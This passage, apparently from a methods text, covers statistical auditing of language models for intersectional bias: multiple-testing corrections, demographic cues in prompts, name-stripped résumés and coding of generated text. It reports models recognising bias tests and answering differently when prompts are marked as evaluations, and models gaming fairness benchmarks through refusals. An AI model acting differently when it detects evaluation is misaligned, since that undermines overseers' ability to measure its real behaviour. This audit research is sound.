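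| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | All three |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 0.0038 | 0.0071 | All three |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0107 | Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.0036 | 0.0045 | 0.0143 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.0170 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 | 0.0179 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
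| 6 | 0.0240 | 0.0036 | 0.0056 | 0.0214 | None |
| 7 | 0.0900 | 0.0036 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | None |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, here 0.05/14 = 0.0036, as the significance threshold for every test. This limits the chance of one or more false positives across all 14 tests to at most 5%. Two of the p-values fall below the threshold.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the third result passes because 0.0040 is below 0.05/12, and the fourth fails.

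The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the disparities reported. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/14, and reports every result up to the last one that passes. Here the fifth is the last to pass, so the auditor reports five results, including the fourth, which missed its own threshold. An auditor who reports 100 disparities this way should expect no more than about five false ones. Bommasani and colleagues used this method for their corrected pymetrics figures.

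Bonferroni and Holm protect against false alarms however the tests are related. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, but pairwise comparisons between cells do not always meet either condition. A stricter version works under any dependence, but with 14 tests it divides every threshold by 3.25 and would keep only the first result in the table.

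Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be when tests overlap. An audit that tests women, then Black people, then Black women includes Black women in all three tests, so its false alarms tend to coincide. An and Kim (2025), in *Beg to DIFfer*, studied this problem in educational testing, where analysts check whether an exam question is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. They simulated 1,000 examinees and compared Black with white examinees, low with high incomes, and low-income Black with high-income white examinees. When the question was unbiased, Bonferroni produced false alarms in fewer than the intended 5% of trials, and fewer still when race and income overlapped more.

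To correct for this, they fit a model of the exam without bias and use it to generate many artificial data sets. They run all three tests on each data set and record the smallest p-value. The adjusted p-value for a real result is the share of these recorded values that are smaller than its original p-value. This brought the family-wise error rate back to about 5%.

An and Kim describe a second problem that no correction for the number of tests solves. When they made a question harder for low-income examinees only, comparisons by race, and by race and income together, also flagged it too often because the groups contained many of the same people. An auditor can avoid the overlap between race and sex by writing the same number of prompts for every cell. But comparing Black women with white men would still pick up a pure sex gap, as it did at the retailer in the earlier example.

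### Testing the largest gap, or testing in stages

A permutation test can account for the search for the highest and lowest groups. The auditor measures the largest gap between any two groups, then shuffles the group labels at random and measures the largest gap again, repeating the shuffle and measurement several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the original.

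With 14 groups of 50 and selection rates near 50%, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averages 24 points when the labels are shuffled, and exceeds about 34 points in only 5% of shuffles. An observed gap of 30 points would therefore not be significant at the 5% level, although it would be in an ordinary z-test on those two groups alone, where the threshold is 20 points.

The shuffle must match the audit's design. If every résumé appears under every group's name, the auditor should shuffle the group labels within each résumé. If the audit is meant to generalise to new names, the auditor should move each name between groups together with all its answers. Shuffling individual answers would wrongly treat repeated answers as independent.

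Hierarchical testing reduces the number of tests by starting with large groups. The auditor first tests whether a model treats any broad groups differently and divides them further only if it does. Debelak's FairTree, for example, tests every listed characteristic with a Bonferroni correction, splits the data at the strongest difference, and repeats the procedure within each part.

In simulations with 100 cases and no real disparity, FairTree falsely detected a disparity in 2% to 4% of data sets. SliceLine, an existing program that searches for subgroups on which a model performs poorly, did so in 94% when Debelak adjusted it to be more sensitive. At its default setting, SliceLine detected no disparities, even in simulations that contained real ones.

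FairTree still detects disparities poorly when the minority is small. In samples of 500 with a moderate disparity, its better version detected it 91% of the time when the minority had 100 members but only 32% when it had 50. Testing in stages can also miss fairness gerrymandering, because a procedure that starts with single characteristics would find no gap and stop before reaching the subgroups. Starting with a test of the largest gap among all the cells avoids this.

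### What correction costs small groups

All three corrections work from p-values, so they favour large groups. Suppose the benchmark selection rate is 50%. The p-value of 0.003 in the table could come from a group of 2,000 people with a rate 3.3 percentage points below the benchmark, and the p-value of 0.024 from a group of 50 with a rate 16 points below it. All three would report the first group and drop the second.

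A stricter threshold also reduces statistical power. If a group of 50 has a true rate of 30%, an uncorrected test against the 50% benchmark has about an 85% chance of detecting the gap. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 tests, that chance falls to about 45%. Restoring the original power would take about 80% more people, but an employer with only 50 Black women on its records has no more to add.

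Critics of correction can therefore argue that it protects companies at the expense of the groups that an intersectional audit is supposed to help. Without correction, though, an employer or developer may face a public accusation based on noise, and Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model to remove a nonexistent disparity can make it less accurate for everyone.

The same dispute reached an American appeals court in an age discrimination case. Pittsburgh Glass Works, a maker of car windows, dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009. Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over, but the plaintiffs were all over 50 and claimed that the dismissals had disproportionately affected their age group. Including workers in their forties would have hidden that gap. The company objected that plaintiffs could gerrymander age groups until one produced a significant result.

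In *Rudolph Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, Chief Judge Smith (2017) allowed the age-subgroup claim. Smith accepted that choosing groups to fit the data can invalidate the usual significance tests, but left that problem to trial judges. A judge can check whether the result holds at other age cutoffs and whether there is a reason for the cutoff apart from the data. According to Schachtman Law, a legal site, the trial court had excluded the plaintiffs' statistics expert partly because he had not used a Bonferroni correction. Smith's court vacated the exclusion and sent the question back to the trial court. Three other federal appeals courts had rejected such subgroup claims, one of them because an employer could not achieve parity among a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups".

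How strict the correction should be depends on what happens after a positive result. If the result only leads to another round of prompts, a false positive does little harm and Benjamini-Hochberg is strict enough. A public accusation against a named company requires Holm or a permutation test. In either case, the auditor has to count every test that could have been reported, so someone who tests 14 cells and publishes only the result for Black women has to correct for all 14.

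Auditors can reduce the disadvantage to small groups by deciding in advance which ones matter most. For example, they could test two priority cells at a threshold of 0.01 each and divide the remaining 0.03 among the other 12. The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%, but the threshold for the two priority cells is almost three times as lenient as the 0.0036 from an equal split. Partial pooling is another option, despite its drawbacks.

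### Corrections in published audits

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested whether language models explain people's successes and failures differently depending on who they are. They described a named person of a stated race, religion or nationality who, for example, won a mathematics competition. The model then assigned probabilities to four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. The score was

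d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

so a positive score means that the model mostly credits or blames the person.

Combining fifteen nationalities, two genders, ten settings such as school or sport, and two outcomes gives 600 tests for a single model. Across three models and all the characteristics, there were 2,940 tests.

| Model | Tests | Significant without correction | After Benjamini-Hochberg | After Holm |
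|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 1,080 | 868 (80%) | 858 (79%) | 699 (65%) |
| Qwen-32B | 1,080 | 866 (80%) | 859 (80%) | 705 (65%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 780 | 678 (87%) | 674 (86%) | 611 (78%) |

The Holm correction removed 397 results, but Benjamini-Hochberg removed only 21 because its threshold loosens as more tests pass. When 80% pass, the cutoff is about 0.04, hardly stricter than the uncorrected 0.05.

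These counts are weak evidence of bias, because each test checks whether one group's score differs from zero and does not compare groups. If a model's score were 0.4 for every group, every test could be significant and remain so after any correction, even though the model treated all groups identically. Raj and colleagues also describe differences between groups, but showing that those differences are real requires testing them directly.

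Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) corrected for multiple testing in only part of their analysis. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, they asked three models for advice in nine areas of life under Chilean names associated with high or low social status. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across areas, models and measures. Their main pattern was that high- and low-status names received different employment advice, which they call descriptive because of this limited correction. One model's advice was more positive in tone for high-status names and another's for low-status names, while the third showed no significant difference in tone. They also advise choosing measures in advance, since reporting only the significant ones produces false positives.

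### An atlas of discovered cases

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched for bias on a much larger scale. They studied agents, programs that use a language model to make decisions and act for someone. They took 268 activities from a government survey of how Americans spend their time and paired each with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 pairings.

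For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions. It then played 20 fictional people, or personas, from each group and chose an action for each persona. In one scenario, a person with a spreading rash can book a clinic appointment in an app or call another clinic. GPT-5.4 chose the app for 18 of the 20 Asian personas but for none of the Pacific Islander or Native American ones.

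The researchers first ran about a third of the personas and discarded the scenario if the largest gap between groups was below 12 points. Otherwise, they ran all 20 personas per group and kept the scenario if the p-value was below 0.05. When a pairing failed, GPT-5.4 could use the previous gap and p-value to write a new scenario, for up to three attempts. The researchers then removed scenarios that were incoherent or hinted at the characteristic being tested, leaving 506 cases.

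Their significance test simulates data in which all groups behave alike and compares the largest gaps, so it accounts for picking the two most extreme groups within a scenario, but not for testing 804 pairings or making repeated attempts. With three attempts, a pairing with no real effect has about a 14% chance of producing a significant result (1 − 0.95³). If none of the 804 pairings had a real effect, the search would still have found about 115 with significant results.

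The atlas has more than four times that number, so chance cannot explain most of them. The researchers also reran 306 scenarios on two other models, and the groups' choices followed the same order in 93% of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94% on Qwen3.8-Max. Individual results are less certain. For example, a scenario about reserving childcare has a p-value of 0.036, which would not remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the 804 pairings.

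Alexander and colleagues describe the 506 cases as discovered cases and do not estimate how common such bias is. Dividing 506 by 804 does not show that agents are biased in 63% of everyday decisions, because the researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to look for dilemmas that a model might resolve differently for different groups, and they replaced scenarios that showed no gap. The total also depends on how many attempts they allowed, since the same agents would have produced more cases with ten attempts and fewer with one. To estimate a rate, the researchers would have had to sample scenarios without regard to the results and count the ones with no gap too.

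A list of 506 cases also doesn't show which ones matter. The researchers showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and asked which of the two deserved priority in a review of AI bias. Across 8,010 choices, people favoured cases with higher stakes, such as health, and their written explanations often mentioned how many people a situation affects. They also favoured cases in which every persona in some group made the same choice. The size of the gap mattered only for political ideology, and people gave gender identity cases the lowest priority.

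The top-ranked case was about whether to chat with other applicants before a job interview, and the lowest-ranked was about whether to prolong a child's bedtime reading. Individuals agreed with one another on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time. Their combined choices put 36 cases significantly above average and 34 below. When the choices were randomly shuffled, an average of only 17 cases differed significantly from average. The rankings therefore contain real information, but some of those 70 cases probably stood out by chance.

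These priorities are a poor guide to harm. Some participants dismissed a gap because it matched their own stereotypes. For example, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger tried the door, and one participant thought this fitted how women behave. The researchers had also told participants that every case was statistically significant, although they had not corrected for the number of tests. Unanimity is also less striking than it looks, because a group that makes a choice 90% of the time will be unanimous in 12% of samples of 20.

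### Exploring and confirming

An auditor can search freely for gaps between subgroups and still make reliable claims by using separate data to explore and to confirm. In the exploratory sample, the auditor may try any grouping, measure or task. The auditor then writes down a short list of specific claims, including the direction of each gap, the comparison group and the test, and checks each claim once on a new sample.

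Suppose the exploratory sample covers 14 cells and the auditor selects the three with the lowest rates. Then the confirmatory sample needs only three tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.017, instead of 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The new data also remove the exaggeration caused by selecting the most extreme groups. In the example with no bias, the highest and lowest groups had observed rates of about 62% and 38%. In a new sample both would average 50%, and the apparent ratio of 0.61 would disappear.

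With personnel records, the auditor has to divide a fixed number of people between the two samples, which hurts small groups most. For characteristics with several unordered categories, Debelak's FairTree still splits the data, using half to rank the categories and the other half to test for a difference. An auditor of a language model can generate a second sample instead, provided the model has not changed. The second sample should contain new résumés and names.

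A confirmatory study of the atlas could keep the 506 scenarios, generate new personas for every group and run each scenario once, with no replacements. The share that remained significant after correction would show how many of the discoveries hold up. That share would not be the rate of bias in everyday decisions, because the scenarios came from a search for gaps.

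## Deciding which group a prompt signals

A second sample of names confirms a finding about Black women only if the names signal Black women. An experiment that puts "Keisha" at the top of a résumé measures only how that name affects the model's output. To support a claim about Black women, an auditor also needs evidence that the name signals a Black woman.

The cue used to signal a user's group can change which group a model appears to favour. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race and gender with a first name, a stated identity or an earlier conversation, and used dialect to signal race alone. No answer should have depended on race or gender. In eight of the nine combinations of model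 and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results on whether Black or white users got more favourable answers. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Many of the gaps between groups were small, so the reversals do not mean that a model was strongly biased in both directions.

### What each cue changes

| Cue | Example | What else it changes | Can it signal Black women? |
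|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Keisha Washington | Class, age, region, how common the name is | Yes, but models may miss the race |
| Stated identity | "I am a Black woman" | Adds a fact that users seldom volunteer | Yes |
| Dialect | A request in African American English | Formality, region, reading level | Only with a second cue for sex |
| Affiliation | A Black women's law association | Skills, politics, leadership | Yes |
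| Assigned persona | "Answer as a Black woman" | Any job, income or views in the description | Yes |
| Conversation | Earlier messages by a Black woman | Topic, length, writing style | Weakly |

Names suit intersectional audits because a first name and surname can signal race and sex together. They also suggest class and age. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that Germans associate "Kevin" with a low social class. First names suggest age because they go in and out of fashion. A model may also respond differently to a rare name simply because it occurred less often in the training text.

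Auditors can control some of this. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) mostly gave men and women of the same race matching surnames, such as Todd and Emily Walsh or Jamal and Lakisha Washington. Comparing Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington still changes the first name, the surname, and whatever class they suggest.

Stating an identity in the prompt specifies the intersection exactly and implies less about class or age than a name does. But developers train models to be careful about race and sex, so an explicit label might hide a bias that a name would reveal. Two recent comparisons found little sign of this. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six cues on seven models and found larger differences between groups when the prompt stated the characteristic than when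 it only hinted at it. They varied one characteristic at a time, because testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so the pattern may not hold for intersecting groups. Young and Matthews crossed race with sex and, with either cue, found no difference in pain care that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests across the whole study.

Using dialect to signal a group also changes the wording of the request. When Tonneau and colleagues translated prompts into African American English, the text also scored as easier to read on a standard measure of sentence and word length. OLMo-2, one of the three models they tested, never identified the writers as Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other two. The wording apparently changed the answers without any inference about race, but a Black user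 who writes in the dialect still gets the different answer.

An auditor can also tell the model to adopt an identity and examine what it writes in that role. In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) asked models five questions under six personas, including a disabled Black woman in corporate America and a young male gamer. The personas differ in job, income and politics as well as identity, so an auditor cannot attribute differences in the answers to the group. Giving the same job, income and politics to a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man would fix this. Even then, the answers would show how a model imitates a group, which may differ from how it treats people in that group.

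### Résumés with the names removed

Some employers remove names before screening to prevent discrimination. What remains may still reveal the applicant's group, a problem known as demographic leakage.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Models identified both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, while its accuracy on gender rose from roughly chance to near-perfect as the researchers added activities, volunteering and hobbies.

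Across 18 models, Chinese men ranked highest on average. Malay women ranked last when models scored each résumé separately. But these markers can also signal skills. Some men's résumés listed a robotics club and some women's listed baking, and an employer might reasonably prefer the robotics club. The researchers reply that the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. The Chinese version also won most often when the résumés differed only in language. But a Singaporean employer may find Mandarin useful, so that result does not fully separate ethnicity from skill.

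Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested how much the other markers alone reveal about ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name* with 620 Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language. Models identified the intended background (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) from descriptions of community work and interests 75.7% of the time. That average includes résumés with explicit cues, which every model got right. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model.

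Recognising a group did not lead to measurably different treatment. Any common difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. The shortlisting test was less informative because most models shortlisted every applicant.

A model that writes résumés can add the cues itself. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each with 40 names, some German and some Turkish, and asked for résumés in German. They chose first names popular in 1985, to fit applicants aged 40, and gave each pair of male and female names the same surname. Then they deleted the names from the résumés and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple program that weighs how often words occur still identified whether the deleted name was male or female in 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7%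 of Gemini's, compared with 50% by guessing. It could barely tell whether the name had been German or Turkish.

Much of the signal came from words for "specialist". The models tended to use the neutral *Fachkraft* for women, while GPT-4o-mini favoured the gendered *Fachmann* for men. The clean-up merged *Fachmann* with its feminine form but left *Fachkraft* unchanged, so merging all three might remove much of the signal. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether the signal would affect screening software. The result still matters to auditors because résumés that a model writes for different names still differ after the names are removed.

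### Whether a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a bias test may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models, in a new session, prompts they had already answered and asked what each prompt was for. When a prompt presented four copies of one application side by side under names associated with different races, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They had also ranked the four copies equal in every case.

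The models did exactly the same when the copies of an application differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so identical content seems to be enough to reveal the test. When the applications also differed in quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. But when asked to choose from a list of possible purposes, they picked the fairness test for 70% of these prompts and for 74% of similar prompts with no racial contrast, so the list apparently suggested the answer.

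An audit's results can change if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values distort their answers, reports that this bias fell greatly for almost all the models when each prompt began with a note that it was part of an evaluation. This evidence is indirect because the bias did not concern demographic groups. Auditors can reduce the risk of recognition by submitting one application at a time or varying the applications' quality. A natural dialect or a real conversation presumably looks less like a test than a bare label does, but Vohra and Ravikiran tested only names.

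### How misassignment shrinks a gap

A model may also fail to connect a cue with the intended group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race, its answer was "Black" for 99.3% of prompts that stated the user was Black, but for between 8.6% and 35.6% of prompts with Black-associated names, depending on the list of names.

Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants it takes for white and 40% of those it takes for Black. If it takes 35.6% of the applicants with Black-associated names for Black and the rest for white, it recommends 0.356 × 40% + 0.644 × 60% = 52.9% of them. Assuming it reads every white-associated name as white, the auditor measures a gap of 7.1 points instead of 20, and an impact ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.67. The model now passes the four-fifths rule. In general,

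measured gap = (share of Black names read as Black − share of white names read as Black) × gap between applicants read as white and as Black

Detecting the full gap with 80% power takes about 95 independent answers per group, and detecting the diluted gap takes about 760. An interaction between race and sex is diluted by errors in reading either one. If the model also misreads the sex of 5% of names, independently of race, the hospital's interaction of −15 points would appear as −4.8.

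An auditor could divide the measured gap by 0.356 to recover the original 20 points, but only if the model's answers depend on race through such a reading. OLMo-2's response to dialect suggests that answers can depend on race without one. GPT-5.2 may also have answered "unknown" out of caution. The uncorrected gap of 7.1 points is the right measure of how applicants with those names fare.

Fair-lending analysts have a similar problem with real people when they infer race from surnames and addresses. The result is a probability. Census data show the racial make-up of people with each common surname and where people of each race live, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

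P(Black | surname, address) = P(Black | surname) × P(address | Black) / (the same product summed over all groups)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 6)/(0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2), or 75%. The analyst can then give this applicant a weight of 0.75 in the results for Black applicants and 0.25 in the results for white applicants. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race.

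Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group can understate a gap, even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants each have a 75% chance of being Black, another 1,000 each have a 25% chance, and everyone else is white. Loan officers who meet them approve 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, so they approve 65% of the first thousand and 75% of the second. The weighted approval rates are then 67.5% for Black applicants and 72.5% for white applicants, a gap of 5 points instead of the actual 20. The weighted rates would be accurate if people with the same surname and address were approved at the same rate regardless of race.

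These errors do not affect all groups equally. Gautam and colleagues cite a test on nearly 20,000 people who had written social science articles, in which software that infers race from names misclassified 55% to 75% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African people, but fewer than 10% of white, Chinese and Korean people. Surnames and addresses reveal little about sex, so analysts who want to identify Black women also need first names, which introduce further errors.

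### The person written about and the person writing

In most hiring audits, the cue identifies somebody the model is judging. A cue can also identify the user. A model that rates Black women's résumés fairly might still give Black women worse career advice, which a résumé audit would not detect.

Abeliuk and colleagues use the term "situated interaction audit" for a test of how a model treats its user. The request stays the same while signals about the user, such as name, writing style or stated identity, vary. They recommend choosing signals that occur in real use, crossing them to test intersections, and measuring several aspects of the answer.

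In their Chilean study, every prompt began with "My name is" in Spanish. They used ten names per sex with no class association to test gender alone. To test intersections, they crossed sex with social status, which gave 118 full names. The tone of GPT-4o mini's employment advice was 0.48 standard deviations more favourable for high-status names. Advice to those names also contained fewer hedges such as "perhaps" and fewer boosters such as "clearly", and a judge model rated it 0.26 standard deviations more helpful. Across all nine areas of advice, most differences were small and not significant.

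High-status men got more complex sentences than low-status men, but the difference for women was not significant. The judge model rated advice to high-status women as more helpful than advice to low-status women, with no such effect for men. These results suggest but do not establish that the effect of status depends on sex, because a significant gap for one sex and a non-significant gap for the other may not differ significantly.

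Each of the four combinations of sex and status had about 30 surnames but only one first name, such as Nayareth for low-status women, so the study can't separate the effect of that name from the effect of the group. The low-status surnames were mostly Mapuche (an Indigenous people) or Eastern European, so class also varied with ethnicity. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this overlap because names carry several associations in real life too, and they interpret the results as responses to those associations combined.

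A user may reveal their group over a longer conversation without giving a name. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added questions about salary, benefits and other matters to real conversations from users who had reported their own characteristics. When they asked a large model, Kimi K2.6, to infer these characteristics, it did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of the seven, gender and English proficiency. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged about $360, but individual conversations could shift the recommendation by up to $20,000.

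The topic of conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Topics can differ between groups, so a model that responds only to topic can still give groups different advice. Matching conversations by topic removes the part of the gap that comes from topic, much as controlling for debt removes part of a racial gap in lending.

### Groups that names cannot signal

No first name signals that someone is deaf, gay or depressed. Some names suggest a religion, but a name like Mohammed also suggests an ethnicity and a region. Weeber and colleagues tried names shared by men and women as a cue for non-binary users, then relabelled the group "unisex" because having such a name does not make someone non-binary.

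For these groups, auditors need an affiliation or a statement such as "I was diagnosed with depression". Such a statement may be relevant to the request, and people usually have a reason for mentioning a diagnosis. Comparing a prompt that mentions depression with one that discloses nothing mixes the effect of depression with the effect of disclosing anything personal. A better baseline is a prompt that mentions something of less social significance, such as hay fever.

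Categories often do not transfer between countries. South Indian names often indicate caste, which an American list of names does not cover, and Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's in Germany. A translated American test would therefore miss groups that matter locally.

*Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces inter-JBBQ, a test built around Japanese settings. It covers renting a home, the marriage market, academic research and social etiquette, and combines characteristics such as gender, nationality, salary and education. In one question, two people attend a matchmaking event, and one pays 5,000 yen while the other pays 20,000. The model must say who paid more. The right answer is "unknown" until the researchers add a sentence that shows who paid more.

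When the questions lacked a deciding sentence, GPT-4o correctly chose "unknown" 99.9% of the time. With that sentence added, it was right only 57.9% of the time, so its near-perfect score may reflect caution more than fairness. Swallow, a Japanese model, guessed more often. On a question about humanities PhDs, one version of it chose a woman over a man when only gender was given. It chose the man when both were American, and the woman again when both also earned five million yen. A test of gender alone would miss these reversals, but they may be noise, since the researchers say they had too few questions per combination for statistical tests.

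### Can an auditor switch race?

Counterfactual prompts are supposed to compare an applicant with the same applicant of a different race. Some philosophers and legal scholars, among them Issa Kohler-Hausmann, object that no such comparison exists. In their view, being Black in the United States partly consists of a social position, including where a family could live, which schools admitted its children and how strangers react to them, so race is not a separate trait like a blood type. They argue that without this social position there is no race left to change, but if an auditor includes it, much else about the applicant changes along with race.

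The objection affects how auditors choose names. An auditor who worries that "Lakisha" signals poverty might replace it with a Black-associated name common among graduates' children. The auditor would say that this removes a confound, but a critic would say that it removes part of what race means in a society where race and poverty are linked. More data cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as race. The interaction formula has the same difficulty, because it compares Black women with Black men and white women with white men as if being a woman were the same change in both cases, which many writers on intersectionality deny.

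Defenders of audits reply that an audit only has to change the race the decision-maker perceives, not the person's actual race. This is plausible for an employer who reads "Lakisha" and pictures a Black woman, but less convincing for a language model whose answers can shift without any detectable inference about race.

Auditors can defend name substitution with a narrower claim that does not depend on what race is. Replacing one name with another is a well-defined change to a text, and its effect on the output can be measured. An auditor can claim that a model recommends applicants less often under one set of names than under another, for the jobs tested. To claim that this disadvantages Black women, the auditor also needs evidence, which birth or voter records can provide, that Black women have those names more often than other people do. Whether the model's response is wrong is a moral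 or legal judgement. Even if the names make no difference, a Black woman who writes in dialect or states her identity may still get a different answer.

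## Turning free text into measurable outcomes

Even when the name in 500 reference letters clearly signals a Black woman, an auditor still has to choose which features of the letters to measure, because there are no callbacks to count. The auditor then has to decide whether a difference in those features harms anyone.

### When a difference is a harm

Suppose a model writes letters for a man and a woman with the same record, describing him as brilliant and original and her as pleasant and punctual. If the letters lead an employer to interview only the man, they cause allocative harm, even though neither contains anything false or insulting. An auditor can check for this harm by asking people who hire which candidate they would interview.

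Nothing is wrong with a single story about a white surgeon and a Black patient, but there is a problem if the surgeon is white in 990 of 1,000 stories about a surgeon and a patient. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues distinguish distributional harms, which build up over many outputs, from instance harms, which a single output can cause, for example by spelling out a stereotype. An auditor who reads texts one at a time will find only instance harms.

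Some differences between a model's answers to different groups are correct. If a woman and a man both report lower abdominal pain, the model should raise the possibility of pregnancy only with her, and identical advice could endanger her. If the model also suggested weaker pain relief for her, that difference would need a medical reason. Gender cues can also mislead, since a transgender man with a male name may be pregnant. For medical questions, auditors should therefore compare each answer with the right advice for that patient, and then compare the groups' error rates.

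Whether a difference is harmful depends on what people use the text for. Before generating any text, an auditor should write down whom the difference would harm, and how, if it turned out to be real. This also narrows the choice of measure.

| What the auditor measures | Statistic | Suitable test | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coded event, such as an unreserved recommendation | Rate and impact ratio | z-test, or McNemar's test for matched prompts | Whatever the codes leave out |
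| Refusals | Refusal rate | Chi-square test | Whether refusing helps or hurts the group |
| Who appears in the text | Group's share of characters divided by its share of the population | Confidence interval for a proportion | What the characters do |
| Link between group and role | Cramér's V | Chi-square or permutation test | Which group is worse off |
| Distinctive words | Smoothed log-odds | z-score for each word, corrected for many tests | Who does what to whom |
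| Tone or quality | Standardised mean difference | t-test, paired if the prompts match | Whether a kinder tone is better treatment |

### Coded events

The simplest outcome is whether a text contains a particular event. The auditor writes a codebook, a set of rules for labelling the texts, and somebody applies it to each one. If the labels are accurate, the auditor can use the methods of employment audits directly.

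The wording of the code can decide the result. Suppose an auditor has 500 letters for each of two groups and counts those that recommend the candidate without reservation. The counts are 320 (64%) for the first group and 265 (53%) for the second, so the impact ratio is 0.83. A stricter code counts only letters that rank the candidate among the best the writer has known. Only 60 and 30 letters meet it, so the ratio is 0.50. Both gaps are significant (z is 3.5 and 3.3), but the same letters pass the four-fifths rule under the first code and fail it under the second. An auditor can therefore choose the verdict by writing the codebook after reading the letters, or by switching between counting harmful texts and counting harm-free ones.

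A codebook also covers only the patterns its author thought of. Codes for insults and praise, for example, would miss a tendency for letters to describe women's families but men's publications.

### Refusals

Models decline some requests, and an auditor has to decide how to count these. Dropping them can hide a disparity. Suppose a model screening résumés answers every request about applicants who mention hay fever and recommends 60% of them. It declines to assess 40% of applicants who mention depression and recommends 60% of the rest. If the auditor drops the declined requests, both groups have a recommendation rate of 60%. If the auditor counts them as not recommended, the rate for applicants who mention depression falls to 36%, and the impact ratio is 0.6.

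Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Silenced Biases* that many question-and-answer benchmarks count refusals as fair answers, so a model can score well by declining to answer.

Refusals can also be the outcome of interest. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text from an existing dataset, WildGuardMix, and turned them into templates. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template, which gave 32,800 prompts. They sorted the responses from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro into full refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and calculated

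refusal rate = full refusals / (full refusals + partial refusals + compliant answers)

They compared groups with a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if every group had the same rates.

The models usually refused more often when the target was a marginalised group. Among religions, they refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Requests about Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates among nationalities in every model, while requests about Americans, Canadians and the French had rates among the lowest. Only GPT-4o's responses by gender showed no significant difference (p = 0.087).

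Khorramrouz and Levy then tested 24 combined groups on 400 of the requests. When both groups had high refusal rates, as in "Mexican transgender men", the combination's rate usually fell between the two. When one group had a high rate and the other a low one, the combination's rate was generally close to the higher. So the models mostly responded to the more protected identity, with little sign of compounding. In GPT-4o, however, some combinations had higher refusal rates than transgender people alone.

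These refusals protect the groups that get more of them, because the model writes fewer insulting texts about those groups. The same caution would do harm if it made the model refuse to write a birthday poem for a transgender woman. Auditors therefore need to report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. They should also separate partial refusals from full ones. In one partial refusal, a model added a disclaimer but still wrote an essay against giving Canadians important jobs in technology firms.

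### Who appears, and in which role

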